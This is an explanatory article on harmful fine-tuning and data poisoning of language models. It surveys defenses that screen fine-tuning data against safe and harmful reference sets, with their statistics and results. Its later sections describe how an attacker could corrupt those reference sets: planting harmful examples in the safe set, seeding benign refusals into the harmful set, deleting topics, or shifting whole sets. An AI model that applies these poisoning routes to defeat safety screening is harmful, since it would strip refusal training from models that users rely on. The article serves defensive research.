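# Poisoned reference sets: how much contamination defeats distribution-matching data defenses

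## What does it mean to screen training data against a reference set?

A distribution-matching data defense screens the data used to train an AI model. The developer keeps a small reference set of trusted examples, and often a second set of examples known to be harmful. The defense measures how far the new data as a whole lies from each set, and favors the part that is close to the trusted examples and far from the harmful ones. These defenses are meant to counter data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a training set to change how the finished model behaves. They generally assume that any poison is in the new data. If it is in the reference sets instead, the defense compares the new data against a bad standard, and how badly it fails depends on how much of those sets the attacker controls.

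### Why anyone screens fine-tuning data

Much of the recent work concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model a little further on examples of the behavior someone wants. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar responses more likely. This doesn't take much data; OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets the minimum at 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads a file and gets back a customized model.

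Before release, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer mixes some harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, into an otherwise ordinary dataset. The model still does its stated job after fine-tuning, but it refuses far less.

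In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 examples of summarizing dialogues plus 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test requests that the model goes along with, rose from 4% to 98%. The summaries were as good as those of a model trained after a filter had removed the harmful examples, so a provider who checked only the summaries would have missed the problem. The effect depended heavily on the kind of harmful example. A hundred examples from a milder dataset raised the rate to only 16%, while a hundred with no openly harmful content, which work by shifting the model's identity, raised it to 75% under longer and more aggressive training.

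The damage also grows with the harmful share. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 samples built around math problems and counted harmful answers to 699 malicious prompts. With clean data, 2.05% of the answers were harmful, rising to 10.68% when harmful examples made up 5% of the data, 15.59% at 10% and 27.85% at 25%. This increase is much more gradual than another experiment's jump to 98% at a harmful share of about 9%. The two experiments differ in the model, the harmful examples, the learning rate and the scoring, so neither gives a general threshold. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports high attack success in several aligned models after just ten harmful examples.

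Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even without an attacker. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, severely degraded Qwen2.5's safety but caused no obvious loss in Llama 3.

Providers therefore check what customers send them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4 generation, describes scanning the uploaded data before training and holding a simulated conversation with the model afterwards. Microsoft stops the job if the data fails the scan and blocks deployment if the model fails the conversation test. OpenAI's guide describes testing the finished model in 13 safety categories, and failing can also block deployment. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026 and will stop taking new jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027, but anyone who fine-tunes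 an open-weight model on strangers' data has the same screening problem.

### One example at a time, or all of them together

Microsoft's scan can flag individual lines. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) quotes the error message from a failed job. The message gives a count of 70 for violence and introduces a list of offending line numbers. Ayala's organization needed those lines to build a classifier, but a filter that looks only at a line's content cannot take that into account.

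Missing harmful data is the more dangerous error. When Hu and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation filter over their mixed dataset before training, the attack success rate still reached 75%. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, held it to 7%. On the identity-shifting examples, the moderation filter did better, with a rate of 29% against 53% for Llama Guard, averaged over five runs that varied widely. Akram and colleagues give reasons to expect such misses. An attacker can paraphrase or conceal harmful content, privacy or contract terms may keep the provider from inspecting all the data, and some data does damage without being overtly harmful.

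Comparing distributions tests a sample as a whole. *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022) describes the two-sample problem in statistics as deciding whether two samples came from the same source. A sample can fail even if no single member looks odd. For example, a file of a thousand harmless-looking exchanges can still differ, in its overall mix, from what a trustworthy file for the same task would contain.

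After judging the file as a whole, the developer still has to decide which examples to train on. Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), a 2026 defense, weights each example so that the weighted file lies near safe data and away from harmful data. Other methods also use a reference but score each example separately. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) screens Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, by measuring how closely the change each example would make to the model's parameters resembles the change from 43,469 unsafe responses in SafeRLHF, another public dataset. It then removes the 20% of examples with the closest match. A corrupted reference is therefore a problem for these methods as well as for distribution matching in the strict sense.

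### The two references

Screening involves three sets of data. The candidate data is what the developer wants to screen, such as a customer's upload. The safe reference is a small set of examples the developer trusts; researchers who work on images call it the base set. The harmful reference is a set of known harmful examples that the defense tries to keep the training data away from.

The two references usually come from different sources. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026), which introduced SOT, the safe reference has 50 examples and the harmful one has 5,000. The safe examples come from the same task as the customer's data, and someone has to verify them, so each one takes work to produce. In the paper's tests, the benefit leveled off somewhere between 10 and 50 safe examples, but the defense kept improving with more harmful ones, since harm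 comes in many varieties. Few developers would want to write thousands of harmful examples for every new task, so the paper takes them from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels.

Safe and harmful reference examples aren't interchangeable. *Two to Tango* (2026), which uses reference examples directly in training, warns against treating a harmful pair as a safe one, because training would then move the model toward the harmful behavior. Any harmful pairs included in the calculation must have a minus sign. The same reasoning applies when a defense measures distance to reference examples. A harmful example placed among the safe ones is worse than a useless one, because it makes the defense favor data it should reject.

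### How far apart are two sets of texts?

Before it can measure anything, a defense has to turn texts into numbers. An embedding is the vector, a long list of numbers, by which a model represents a text, and texts that the model treats as similar get vectors that lie close together. SOT takes the vector from the last layer of the safety-trained model, at the final token (word fragment) of the prompt and response together. It then compares two vectors z and z′ by their cosine distance:

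1 − (z · z′) / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.4.

That gives a distance between two texts. There are several ways to extend it to a distance between two collections, and three of them matter for what follows. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but points on a line are enough to show how each works. Let P have half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let Q have half at 0 and half at 2.

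Total variation distance (TV) is the share of mass on which the two distributions differ:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here the two distributions agree at 0 and differ by ½ at 1 and by ½ at 2, so TV is ½ × (½ + ½) = 0.5. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It ignores how close points are to each other, which makes it a poor tool for screening. Two samples of different texts will almost never share an exact embedding, so TV computed directly from the samples is almost always 1, whatever the texts contain. Its value is theoretical, as it sets the limit on how well any test could tell two sources apart.

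The Wasserstein distance, also called optimal transport or earth mover distance, is the least cost of moving the mass of one distribution onto the other:

W(P, Q) = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the distance from point i of P to point j of Q, and Tᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that moves between them. The minimum is over all transport plans T that take exactly the mass P has at each point and deliver exactly the mass Q has at each point. In the example, the mass at 0 stays there and the half at 1 moves a distance of 1, so the total is ½ × 1 = 0.5. SOT uses this formula with cosine distance as Cᵢⱼ.

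Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, for instance exp(−(x − y)²/2), which is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they separate. The kernel implicitly gives every point a vector of features, and MMD is the distance between the average feature vectors μ of the two distributions. Shekhar and colleagues define it as

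MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

and its square works out to the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them. For the example that is 0.803 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.197, so MMD is about 0.44. To decide whether such a number is large, the usual method is to pool the two samples, reshuffle them into two random groups a few hundred times, and see whether the real split gives a larger value than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

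The three distances part ways when the second point of Q moves from 2 out to 5.

| Second point of Q | TV | Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| at 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.71 |

TV stays the same. The Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to how far the mass moves, and MMD rises but is already close to its ceiling of about 0.707 for a change that involves half the mass.

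### What the defense takes on trust

All three distances are symmetric, meaning the distance from P to Q equals the distance from Q to P. A large distance therefore shows that two collections differ, but not which one is at fault. The developer decides this in advance by calling one of them the reference. Any flaw in the reference then carries into every later decision, and the defense has no internal way to detect it.

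In one experiment in the SOT paper, changing the safe reference set made the defense worse than no defense, with no attacker involved. Another language model scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers. The score was 0.426 with no defense and 0.197 with the defense in its normal form, but it rose to 0.543 when the researchers replaced the task-specific safe examples with general ones from BeaverTails. A plausible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that safe answers in BeaverTails respond to risky questions, so their embeddings may lie close to those of harmful exchanges. The paper lists dependence on the quality of both references among its limitations.

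An attacker can poison either the candidate data or the reference data. In candidate poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data under inspection, which is the attack these defenses are designed to catch. Akram and colleagues state the assumption that the attacker controls only the uploaded data. Nguyen and colleagues likewise place the attack in the customer's dataset, and they assume the provider has its own alignment data and harmful examples. Research on candidate poisoning is increasingly taking on harder cases. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), for example, considers whether poisoned examples survive the quality filters that a developer may apply first. In reference poisoning, the attacker corrupts the safe or the harmful reference. The candidate data may then be clean, or it may contain harmful examples that the altered reference lets through.

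The two attacks are measured with different percentages, which are easy to confuse. The harmful share is the percentage of the candidate data that is harmful, while the contamination rate, ε, is the fraction of a reference set that the attacker controls. In the simplest model, Huber contamination, the observed reference is (1 − ε) parts clean data and ε parts anything the attacker chooses. The same percentage can require an attacker to supply very different numbers of examples. In SOT's default setup, a 10% harmful share means 500 of the 5,000 candidate examples, while a 10% contamination rate means five examples in the safe reference.

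## How do defenses with a safe and a harmful reference decide what to keep?

SOT uses both references at once to weight the candidate examples, then discards those with the lowest weights. Other defenses use different kinds of reference, such as word counts, training losses or a model deliberately made unsafe.

### The pull and the push

In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, SOT weights candidate data using embeddings from a safety-trained model. That model stays frozen during the weighting, so harmful candidate data cannot change the embeddings used to weight it.

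Each candidate i gets a weight wᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so together they form a distribution over the candidate data, P(w). The safe reference Q and the harmful reference M are distributions too, but with fixed, equal weights. Each of 50 safe examples has a weight of 1/50, and each of 5,000 harmful examples has a weight of 1/5,000. SOT looks for the w that minimizes

(1 − λ) · OT(P(w), Q) − λ · OT(P(w), M)

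Here OT is the Wasserstein distance. The term with Q pulls the weighted data toward the safe reference. The term with M has a minus sign, so it pushes the data away from the harmful reference. λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and the default of 0.5 weights the two terms equally.

A small example shows why both are useful. Suppose each reference had only one example. All the candidate mass would have to travel to that one point, and at λ = 0.5 the objective would reduce to

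Σᵢ wᵢ · ½ (distance from i to the safe example − distance from i to the harmful example)

An ordinary candidate at distance 0.2 from the safe example and 0.6 from the harmful one scores −0.20. A candidate that looks like an ordinary task but has harmful content might lie at 0.2 from the safe example and 0.1 from the harmful one, for a score of +0.05. Lower scores are better, so the defense shifts weight from the harmful candidate to the ordinary one. The pull toward the safe example could not separate them on its own, because both are 0.2 away from it.

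In the paper's examples, the pull alone gave a high weight to a request to put a list of sexual terms in lower case, apparently because it looked like a routine formatting task. The push alone gave low weights to a harmless description of a news program that mentioned crime and to a polite refusal to give out a singer's home address. The full method handled all three correctly, but the examples are hand-picked.

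With many reference examples, the transport plan also has to meet a quota. It must deliver exactly 1/50, or 2%, of the candidate weight to every safe example, however few candidates resemble it. If SOT minimized only the pull, and did so exactly, it would put 2% of the weight on the candidate nearest to each safe example, leaving at most 50 candidates with any weight. Every safe example is therefore guaranteed to influence which candidates the defense favors.

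SOT stops far short of that extreme, partly because it smooths the transport plan. Exact transport is slow to compute, and the best plan can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, which makes it awkward to optimize. SOT instead finds the plan T that minimizes

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − γ H(T), where H(T) = −Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ln Tᵢⱼ

H is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the plan spreads mass over many pairs. The standard Sinkhorn algorithm solves this quickly. It starts from a table with the entry exp(−Cᵢⱼ/γ) for each pair, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each row sums to its candidate's weight and each column sums to its reference example's share. SOT sets γ to 0.1, so a pair at distance 0.1 starts with an entry 7.4 times as large as a pair at distance 0.3. Close matches therefore dominate, but more distant ones still count.

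SOT uses both plans to compute the two transport costs, then adjusts w by gradient descent. It repeats this for 250 rounds, each with 200 candidates and all the reference examples. With 5,000 candidates, each one is used about ten times on average. The whole process took about 11 minutes on one of the test datasets.

### From weights to a trained model

SOT ranks the candidates by weight and keeps the top 80%, or 4,000 of 5,000. In the default test 500 of the candidates are harmful, so even a perfect ranking would discard 500 harmless ones. The difference in learned weights is modest. Harmful examples average 0.77 and harmless ones 1.01, on a scale where the overall average is about 1. But the selection depends only on the order of the weights, and in the paper's test nearly all the harmful examples ranked near the bottom.

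The model then trains on the surviving examples for two passes. Examples with higher weights count for more, in proportion to exp(wᵢ), but most count for similar amounts. Even on the scale above, an example with a weight of 1.01 counts only 1.27 times as much as one with a weight of 0.77.

Most of the method's benefit comes from the cut. The paper fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on SlimOrca, a dataset of general instructions, with parts of the method removed one at a time. It then measured each model's harmfulness score, the share of answers to 1,000 unseen malicious prompts that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged harmful. The cut without the weighted training gave 0.205, almost as good as the full method's 0.197. Weighted training without the cut gave 0.377, no better than the 0.360 from deleting a random 20% of the data.

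The safe reference matters much more than the harmful one. Using only the pull toward the safe reference lowered the score to 0.224, while using only the push away from the harmful one gave 0.441, slightly worse than the 0.426 with no defense. Safety fell sharply when λ rose above 0.5. An attacker who could corrupt only one reference would therefore probably do more damage through the safe one, which is a hundredth the size of the harmful one.

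### How SOT compares with its rivals

In the main tests, 10% of the 5,000 candidates came from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models. The harmful reference came from BeaverTails, so SOT had to identify harmful examples from a collection its reference did not include. The table shows harmfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SlimOrca, AGNews (sorting news stories by topic), and two sets of math problems, MetaMathQA and GSM8K.

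| Method | SlimOrca | AGNews | MetaMathQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.426 | 0.291 | 0.371 | 0.403 |
| Random 80% | 0.360 | 0.239 | 0.399 | 0.482 |
| AlpaGasus | 0.352 | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.075 |
| DSIR | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| SEAL | 0.361 | 0.288 | 0.295 | 0.392 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 0.648 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.132 |
| SOT | 0.197 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.074 |

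SOT has the lowest score in every column, but sometimes by very little. On GSM8K, SOT, AlpaGasus and DSIR differ by one or two answers out of 1,000, which is well within chance. AlpaGasus has no reference set and instead uses GPT-4 to grade each example. On another model, Qwen3-8B, SOT and DSIR were nearly tied on SlimOrca, at 0.166 and 0.168, compared with 0.649 for plain fine-tuning.

SOT's advantage over DSIR is often in task performance after fine-tuning. On AGNews, the Llama model classified 85.9% of stories correctly after SOT and 75.7% after DSIR, compared with 87.6% after plain fine-tuning. But with Gemma-3-4B fine-tuned on GSM8K, DSIR produced more helpful answers and beat SOT on the combined score for safety and helpfulness, 0.897 to 0.864.

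The paper also varied the harmful share of the candidate data, and SOT's combined score stayed near 0.8 even when the share was high. In all these tests, the contamination was in the candidate data.

### References made of words, losses and models

DSIR is older than the safety defenses and had a different purpose. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, wanted to pick pretraining text that resembled a chosen target, such as Wikipedia and books. Their method counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in each text and sorts them into 10,000 buckets. It then compares how often each bucket occurs in the target and in the raw data. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the frequencies of bucket j in the target and the raw data, and text i contains zᵢⱼ items from that bucket, the text's weight is

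wᵢ = Πⱼ (pⱼ / qⱼ)^zᵢⱼ

In DSIR, a word that is twice as common in the target as in the raw data doubles a text's weight each time it appears. DSIR then draws texts at random, with higher chances for higher weights. It has no harmful reference and does not measure harm, so when it works as a safety filter, it is probably because harmful examples use different words from the task.

Choosing the wrong target hurts performance even without an attacker. Xie and colleagues selected pretraining data for each of eight tasks and tried every selection on every task. Using the worst selection for a task, instead of the one made for it, lowered F1 (a measure of classification accuracy) by 6% on average, and by 30% for detecting partisan news.

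*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses training itself to measure how useful each candidate example is for safety. It sets up two nested problems. The inner one trains a model on the weighted candidates, and the outer one chooses the weights so that this model has a low average loss on a set of safe examples, meaning that it assigns high probability to the safe responses. The full algorithm trains two copies of the model side by side, the first on the weighted candidates and the second on those plus the safe data. If the second copy fits a candidate worse than the first does, that candidate probably conflicts with safety, and its weight falls. The experiments use a version that needs less compute because it trains only the second copy. Like SOT, SEAL keeps the top 80% of candidates.

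Reported results for SEAL conflict. In tests by Shen and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 rated SEAL's answers to harmful instructions better than those of a plainly fine-tuned model 69% of the time, compared with 54% for DSIR and 56% for random selection. In the SOT paper, DSIR beats SEAL easily. The safe set had 112,000 examples in SEAL's own tests and 50 in the SOT comparison, but the models, harmful data and scoring also differed, so size may not be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues, who built GradShield, also found that SEAL gave no protection in their main test, where the attack success rate was 98% with or without it.

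Even in SEAL's own tests, some of the benefit came from training on less data. On another model, Merlinite-7B, keeping a random 20% of the data improved the safety measure by 15.2 points over plain fine-tuning, slightly more than keeping the 20% that SEAL ranked highest. But when 80% of the data was kept, SEAL's selection gained 15.7 to 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler also judges examples by loss, but while the model trains. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) infer a weight for each candidate example together with the model's parameters. At each step, the model trains on the safe reference and the weighted candidates, with some random noise added. A candidate then gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average for all candidates, and loses weight if its loss is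 above it. Because the model is also learning from the safe reference, harmful candidates tend to have higher loss and so lose weight.

Its safe reference consists of 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, whereas SOT uses ordinary task examples. The method has no harmful reference. When 10% of the candidate data was harmful, the scheduler cut the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B from 33.7% to 1.2%, and it kept the share below 2% with only 100 safe pairs. Even when every candidate was harmful, the share was only 1.8%. The scheduler then had no good data to favor, so much of the protection probably came from training directly on the safe pairs. A corrupted pair would affect the weights and also train the model directly, so the safe reference is doubly important for this method.

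A fourth approach replaces the reference sets with reference models. It responds to a weakness in any method that gives each example a single weight: an attacker can put a harmful exchange inside an otherwise useful example. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, therefore judge each token separately. Their method, Dual-Reference SFT, uses the original safety-trained model and a copy that they made unsafe by fine-tuning it on 2,500 harmful examples. Let r be the probability that the safe model gives a token, divided by the probability that the unsafe model gives it. With the paper's default settings, the token then gets roughly this fraction of the normal training update:

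2r / (1 + r), up to a maximum of 1

If the safe and unsafe models assign a token the same probability, r is 1 and the new model learns the token normally. If the unsafe model assigns it nine times the probability that the safe model does, r is 1/9 and the update shrinks to 20% of normal.

On Llama-2-7B, with harmful exchanges embedded in math problems, this method cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.3%. It worked much less well in other cases, such as on Gemma-3-4B with the exchanges embedded in a dialogue-summary task, where the rate only fell from 90.0% to 75.4%. The method also depends on the quality of the unsafe model, since comparing it with the safe model would provide no information if the two behaved identically. In a test with openly harmful data, An and colleagues got an attack success rate of 14.3% when they built the unsafe model from the full 2,500 examples, 15.1% with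 500 and 19.8% with 250. They warn that the method may miss kinds of harm that those examples don't cover.

GradShield needs the smallest reference. Hu and colleagues take a single harmful prompt and define a safety score as the model's raw score for starting its reply with "I", as in a refusal, minus its raw score for starting with "Sure". To calculate whether training on a candidate would raise or lower this safety score, they take the dot product of the candidate's gradient and the safety score's gradient. They report that the choice of prompt makes little difference. But GradShield also tests the finished model on a larger set of harmful prompts and filters again if the model fails, so it relies on those prompts as well.

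### Is anyone using MMD?

None of these methods uses MMD, and the SOT, SEAL and GradShield experiments include no MMD-based screen among their baselines. MMD doesn't seem to be widely used to screen fine-tuning data for safety, though a less prominent method may use it.

The most similar defenses also compare embeddings with a safe and an unsafe set, but they score each example separately. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranks candidates by their similarity to both sets, using a layer of the model that is especially sensitive to safety. *DataShield* compares it with several other filters on 10,000-example samples of two ordinary instruction datasets. After each filter removed the riskiest 20%, DataShield and the layer-aware filter, the two methods that use the model's internal representations, protected safety best. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) extends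 this kind of filter to more than 400,000 examples in up to 65 languages. In its tests, the model trains on only the 20% of examples with the lowest risk, compared with the 80% kept in the DataShield comparison.

A defender can't tell from a single MMD value for a whole file which examples to remove, but could learn weights as SOT does, using MMD in place of the Wasserstein distance.

### What each defense relies on

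All of these defenses assume that their references are sound. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* describes SOT's effectiveness as "intrinsically linked to the quality and representativeness of the reference datasets". The paper discusses a safe set that is biased or a harmful set that misses some kinds of harm, but not an attacker who plants examples in either one.

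The effect such an attacker could have depends on the number of reference examples and how the method combines them. In an average over 1,000 examples, each example has a thousandth of the influence unless its value is extreme. SOT's quota gives every safe example 2%.

| Method | Reference | Size | How it combines the reference examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOT | Safe examples from the task; harmful examples from BeaverTails | 50 safe; 5,000 harmful | Transport plan with an equal quota for each example in a set |
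| DSIR | Target text | 112,000 examples in SEAL's tests | Adds up word and word-pair counts into one set of frequencies |
| SEAL | Safe examples | 112,000 in its own tests; 50 in SOT's | Average loss over all of them |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Harmful prompts with safe answers | 1,000; also works with 100 | Adds up their losses and trains the model on them |
| Dual-Reference SFT | A safe model and an unsafe copy | 2,500 harmful examples to make the copy | Training absorbs them into the copy's parameters |
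| GradShield | A harmful prompt, plus a safety test of the finished model | 1 prompt for scoring | Nothing to combine; one gradient serves for every candidate |

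## What can an attacker change in a reference set, and by what route?

The contamination rate ε specifies how much of a reference set an attacker controls, but not what the attacker can do with that share. An attacker might add examples, replace existing ones or shift every example slightly. Statisticians have a separate model for each case, and which one fits depends on the attacker's route into the data.

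### Three models of contamination

Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, allows only additions. With P for the clean distribution and A for the attacker's, the mixture described earlier is

(1 − ε) P + ε A

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) describes a version in which exactly (1 − ε)n of the n examples come from P and the other εn come from A. At ε = 10%, a safe reference of 50 examples has 45 clean examples and five planted ones. The attacker chooses A without seeing the clean examples and cannot remove any of them.

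Replacement contamination, which Kamath calls strong contamination, lifts both limits. The developer draws all 50 clean examples, and the attacker then reads them and replaces any five with anything they like. There are still five planted examples, but the attacker has also chosen which five clean ones to remove. This makes replacement the stronger model at any given ε.

In Wasserstein contamination, every example may move, but the average movement has a limit, written here as ρ. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, contrast it with a limit on the share of examples that change. If X is a clean example and X′ is its corrupted version, the two limits are

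- share of examples changed: Pr(X′ ≠ X) ≤ ε
- average movement: E[distance between X and X′] ≤ ρ

Chao and Dobriban illustrate their model with tissue images from several hospitals. Each hospital's equipment alters all of its images a little, so there are no outliers to find. They distinguish three versions of the model. In the weakest, every point moves by the same amount. In a stronger one, the points move independently of one another. In the strongest, the attacker can coordinate the moves across the whole sample.

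Wasserstein contamination has no fixed place in the order because ε measures the share of examples changed, while ρ measures the average movement across all examples. Moving all 50 safe examples by a cosine distance of 0.01 changes 100% of them, with an average movement of 0.01. Replacing one example with another at distance 0.8 changes 2% of them, but the average movement is 0.8/50 = 0.016. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so replacing a share ε of the examples produces an average movement of at most 2ε. An attacker allowed an average movement of ρ = 2ε can therefore produce any distribution that replacing a share ε could, and many others.

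The models also call for different defenses. Kamath points out that replacing a single value with an extreme enough one can move an ordinary average as far as the attacker likes, while the median barely moves. Wasserstein contamination may not produce any extreme values. For estimating the center of a normal distribution under this kind of contamination, Chao and Dobriban prove that no method has a lower worst-case error than the ordinary average, however large the shift. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) reports a similar result, reached with help from GPT-5, that a standard smoothing method estimates a whole density as well as any other method, up to a constant factor. It also reports that a small enough shift is negligible compared with ordinary sampling error. Sampling error shrinks as a dataset grows, so a shift that makes no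 difference with 50 examples could matter with 5,000.

### Four kinds of damage

The most direct attack is to plant harmful examples in the safe reference, and Huber contamination is enough to do this. The planted examples attract candidates that resemble them. In SOT, each planted example also gets its 2% quota of the candidate weight. The effect may be narrow, because harmful candidates unlike the planted examples still lie far from the safe reference. A developer who tested the filter on a broad sample of harmful data might therefore notice little wrong.

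Putting benign examples in the harmful reference makes the defense push away data it should keep, so the trained model is less useful. The model can also become less safe, because SOT discards a fixed share of the candidates, and each harmless example that drops below the cutoff lets another, possibly harmful, example stay in. In SOT's default test, a harmful candidate can survive only if at least 501 harmless ones rank below it. If the benign examples were refusals, the damage to safety would be more direct, because the defense would steer the training data away from refusing.

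An attacker who can replace examples can also delete a topic from the harmful reference, so that the defense no longer pushes away data on that topic. Pure addition cannot do this, because a topic with share p of the clean reference keeps an expected share of at least (1 − ε)p after Huber contamination, which reaches zero only when ε is 100%. Replacement can erase the topic once ε reaches p, so rarer topics take less contamination to erase. Suppose 100 of 5,000 harmful examples concern one topic, so p is 2%. At ε = 2%, a replacement attacker can remove all 100, whereas a Huber attacker leaves about 98 in place.

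Few researchers have studied deletion. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all published work inserts or substitutes text, and recommends more research on removing it. Deletion would be hard to notice, because a reviewer could read every remaining example and find nothing wrong.

Fourth, an attacker can make small changes to many examples. A uniform change of style or format could move all 50 safe examples closer to the harmful ones in embedding space without making any of them harmful. In image classification, attackers already make small changes to part of a dataset. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned images that differ only slightly from clean ones and keep their correct labels, and human inspectors miss most of them. Shifting a whole reference set takes more access, because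 the attacker must control some step that every example passes through.

### Public datasets and the people who label them

The harmful reference usually comes from one of the same few public datasets. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the source of SOT's harmful reference, provides safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers compared pairs of model answers, and counted more than 200 models trained on it.

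Datasets also reuse data from one another. BeaverTails builds on Anthropic's data. The harmful candidates in SOT's main test also came from an Anthropic collection, so they may have been closer to SOT's harmful reference set than the dataset names suggest. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines parts of nine public safety datasets, including BeaverTails, into one corpus. The researchers relabeled everything, accepting a label when three language models agreed and sending disputed cases to people. A developer who pooled the same sources without relabeling them would inherit errors from all nine.

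Someone who only contributes examples to such a dataset is roughly a Huber attacker, while someone who can edit the published file can replace any example in it. An annotator is in between, able to make replacements only within the share of the data they label. Changing one label from harmful to safe removes an example from the pool for the harmful reference and may add it to the pool for the safe one.

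Honest annotators make errors too. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm that compares each label with the labels of similar texts. It flagged an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets, though people did not check every case. In BeaverTails, for example, an answer telling a user that there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books was labeled "unsafe", and in SafeRLHF a list of insults for French people was labeled "safe".

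*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) had three human auditors review disputed labels in small samples, and counted a label as wrong when all three agreed. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs with similar pairs whose labels seemed to conflict with them.

| Dataset | Audit | Labels judged wrong |
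|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | Zhu and colleagues, algorithm | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | Zhu and colleagues, algorithm | 6.96% |
| BeaverTails | Suleymanov and colleagues, human auditors | 14.67% |
| ToxicChat | Suleymanov and colleagues, human auditors | 14.44% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | Zhu and colleagues, algorithm | 12.36% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Zhu and colleagues, algorithm | 15.11% |
| HH-RLHF, training pairs | Song and colleagues, language model | 14.9% |
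| HH-RLHF, test pairs | Song and colleagues, language model | 18.4% |

The two figures for BeaverTails differ by a factor of two, and error counts depend heavily on how strict the judge is. When Song and colleagues gave the HH-RLHF test pairs to two more language models, any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of them. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors in that test set, but all three models confirmed only 38. The algorithm also assumes that similar texts should have the same label, so it could miss an attacker who mislabeled a whole cluster of them.

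Benign texts labeled as harmful may be an especially common error. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a safety classifier and examines texts that the classifier passed as safe but a public benchmark labeled harmful. The classifier's developers judged that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of these cases, and that the text was benign, such as an obvious exaggeration or a paraphrasing exercise. They had an interest in that conclusion, but if they are right, public harmful sets already contain a fair number of benign examples.

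A label can also be correct and still mislead. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two. They judged 43.7% harmful and 44.5% unhelpful, often because the model had produced nonsense or failed to understand. The other 11.8% were acceptable. The crowdworkers had to choose between two answers, often both bad, and had no definition of harm. A developer who drew 50 of these chosen conversations as a safe reference would get about 22 harmful ones without any attack.

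A harmful question in a safe reference set is not by itself a sign of tampering, so a reviewer has to read the answer as well. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), for example, describes a public "safe" dataset of 2,483 pairs, some of which are harmful requests followed by refusals.

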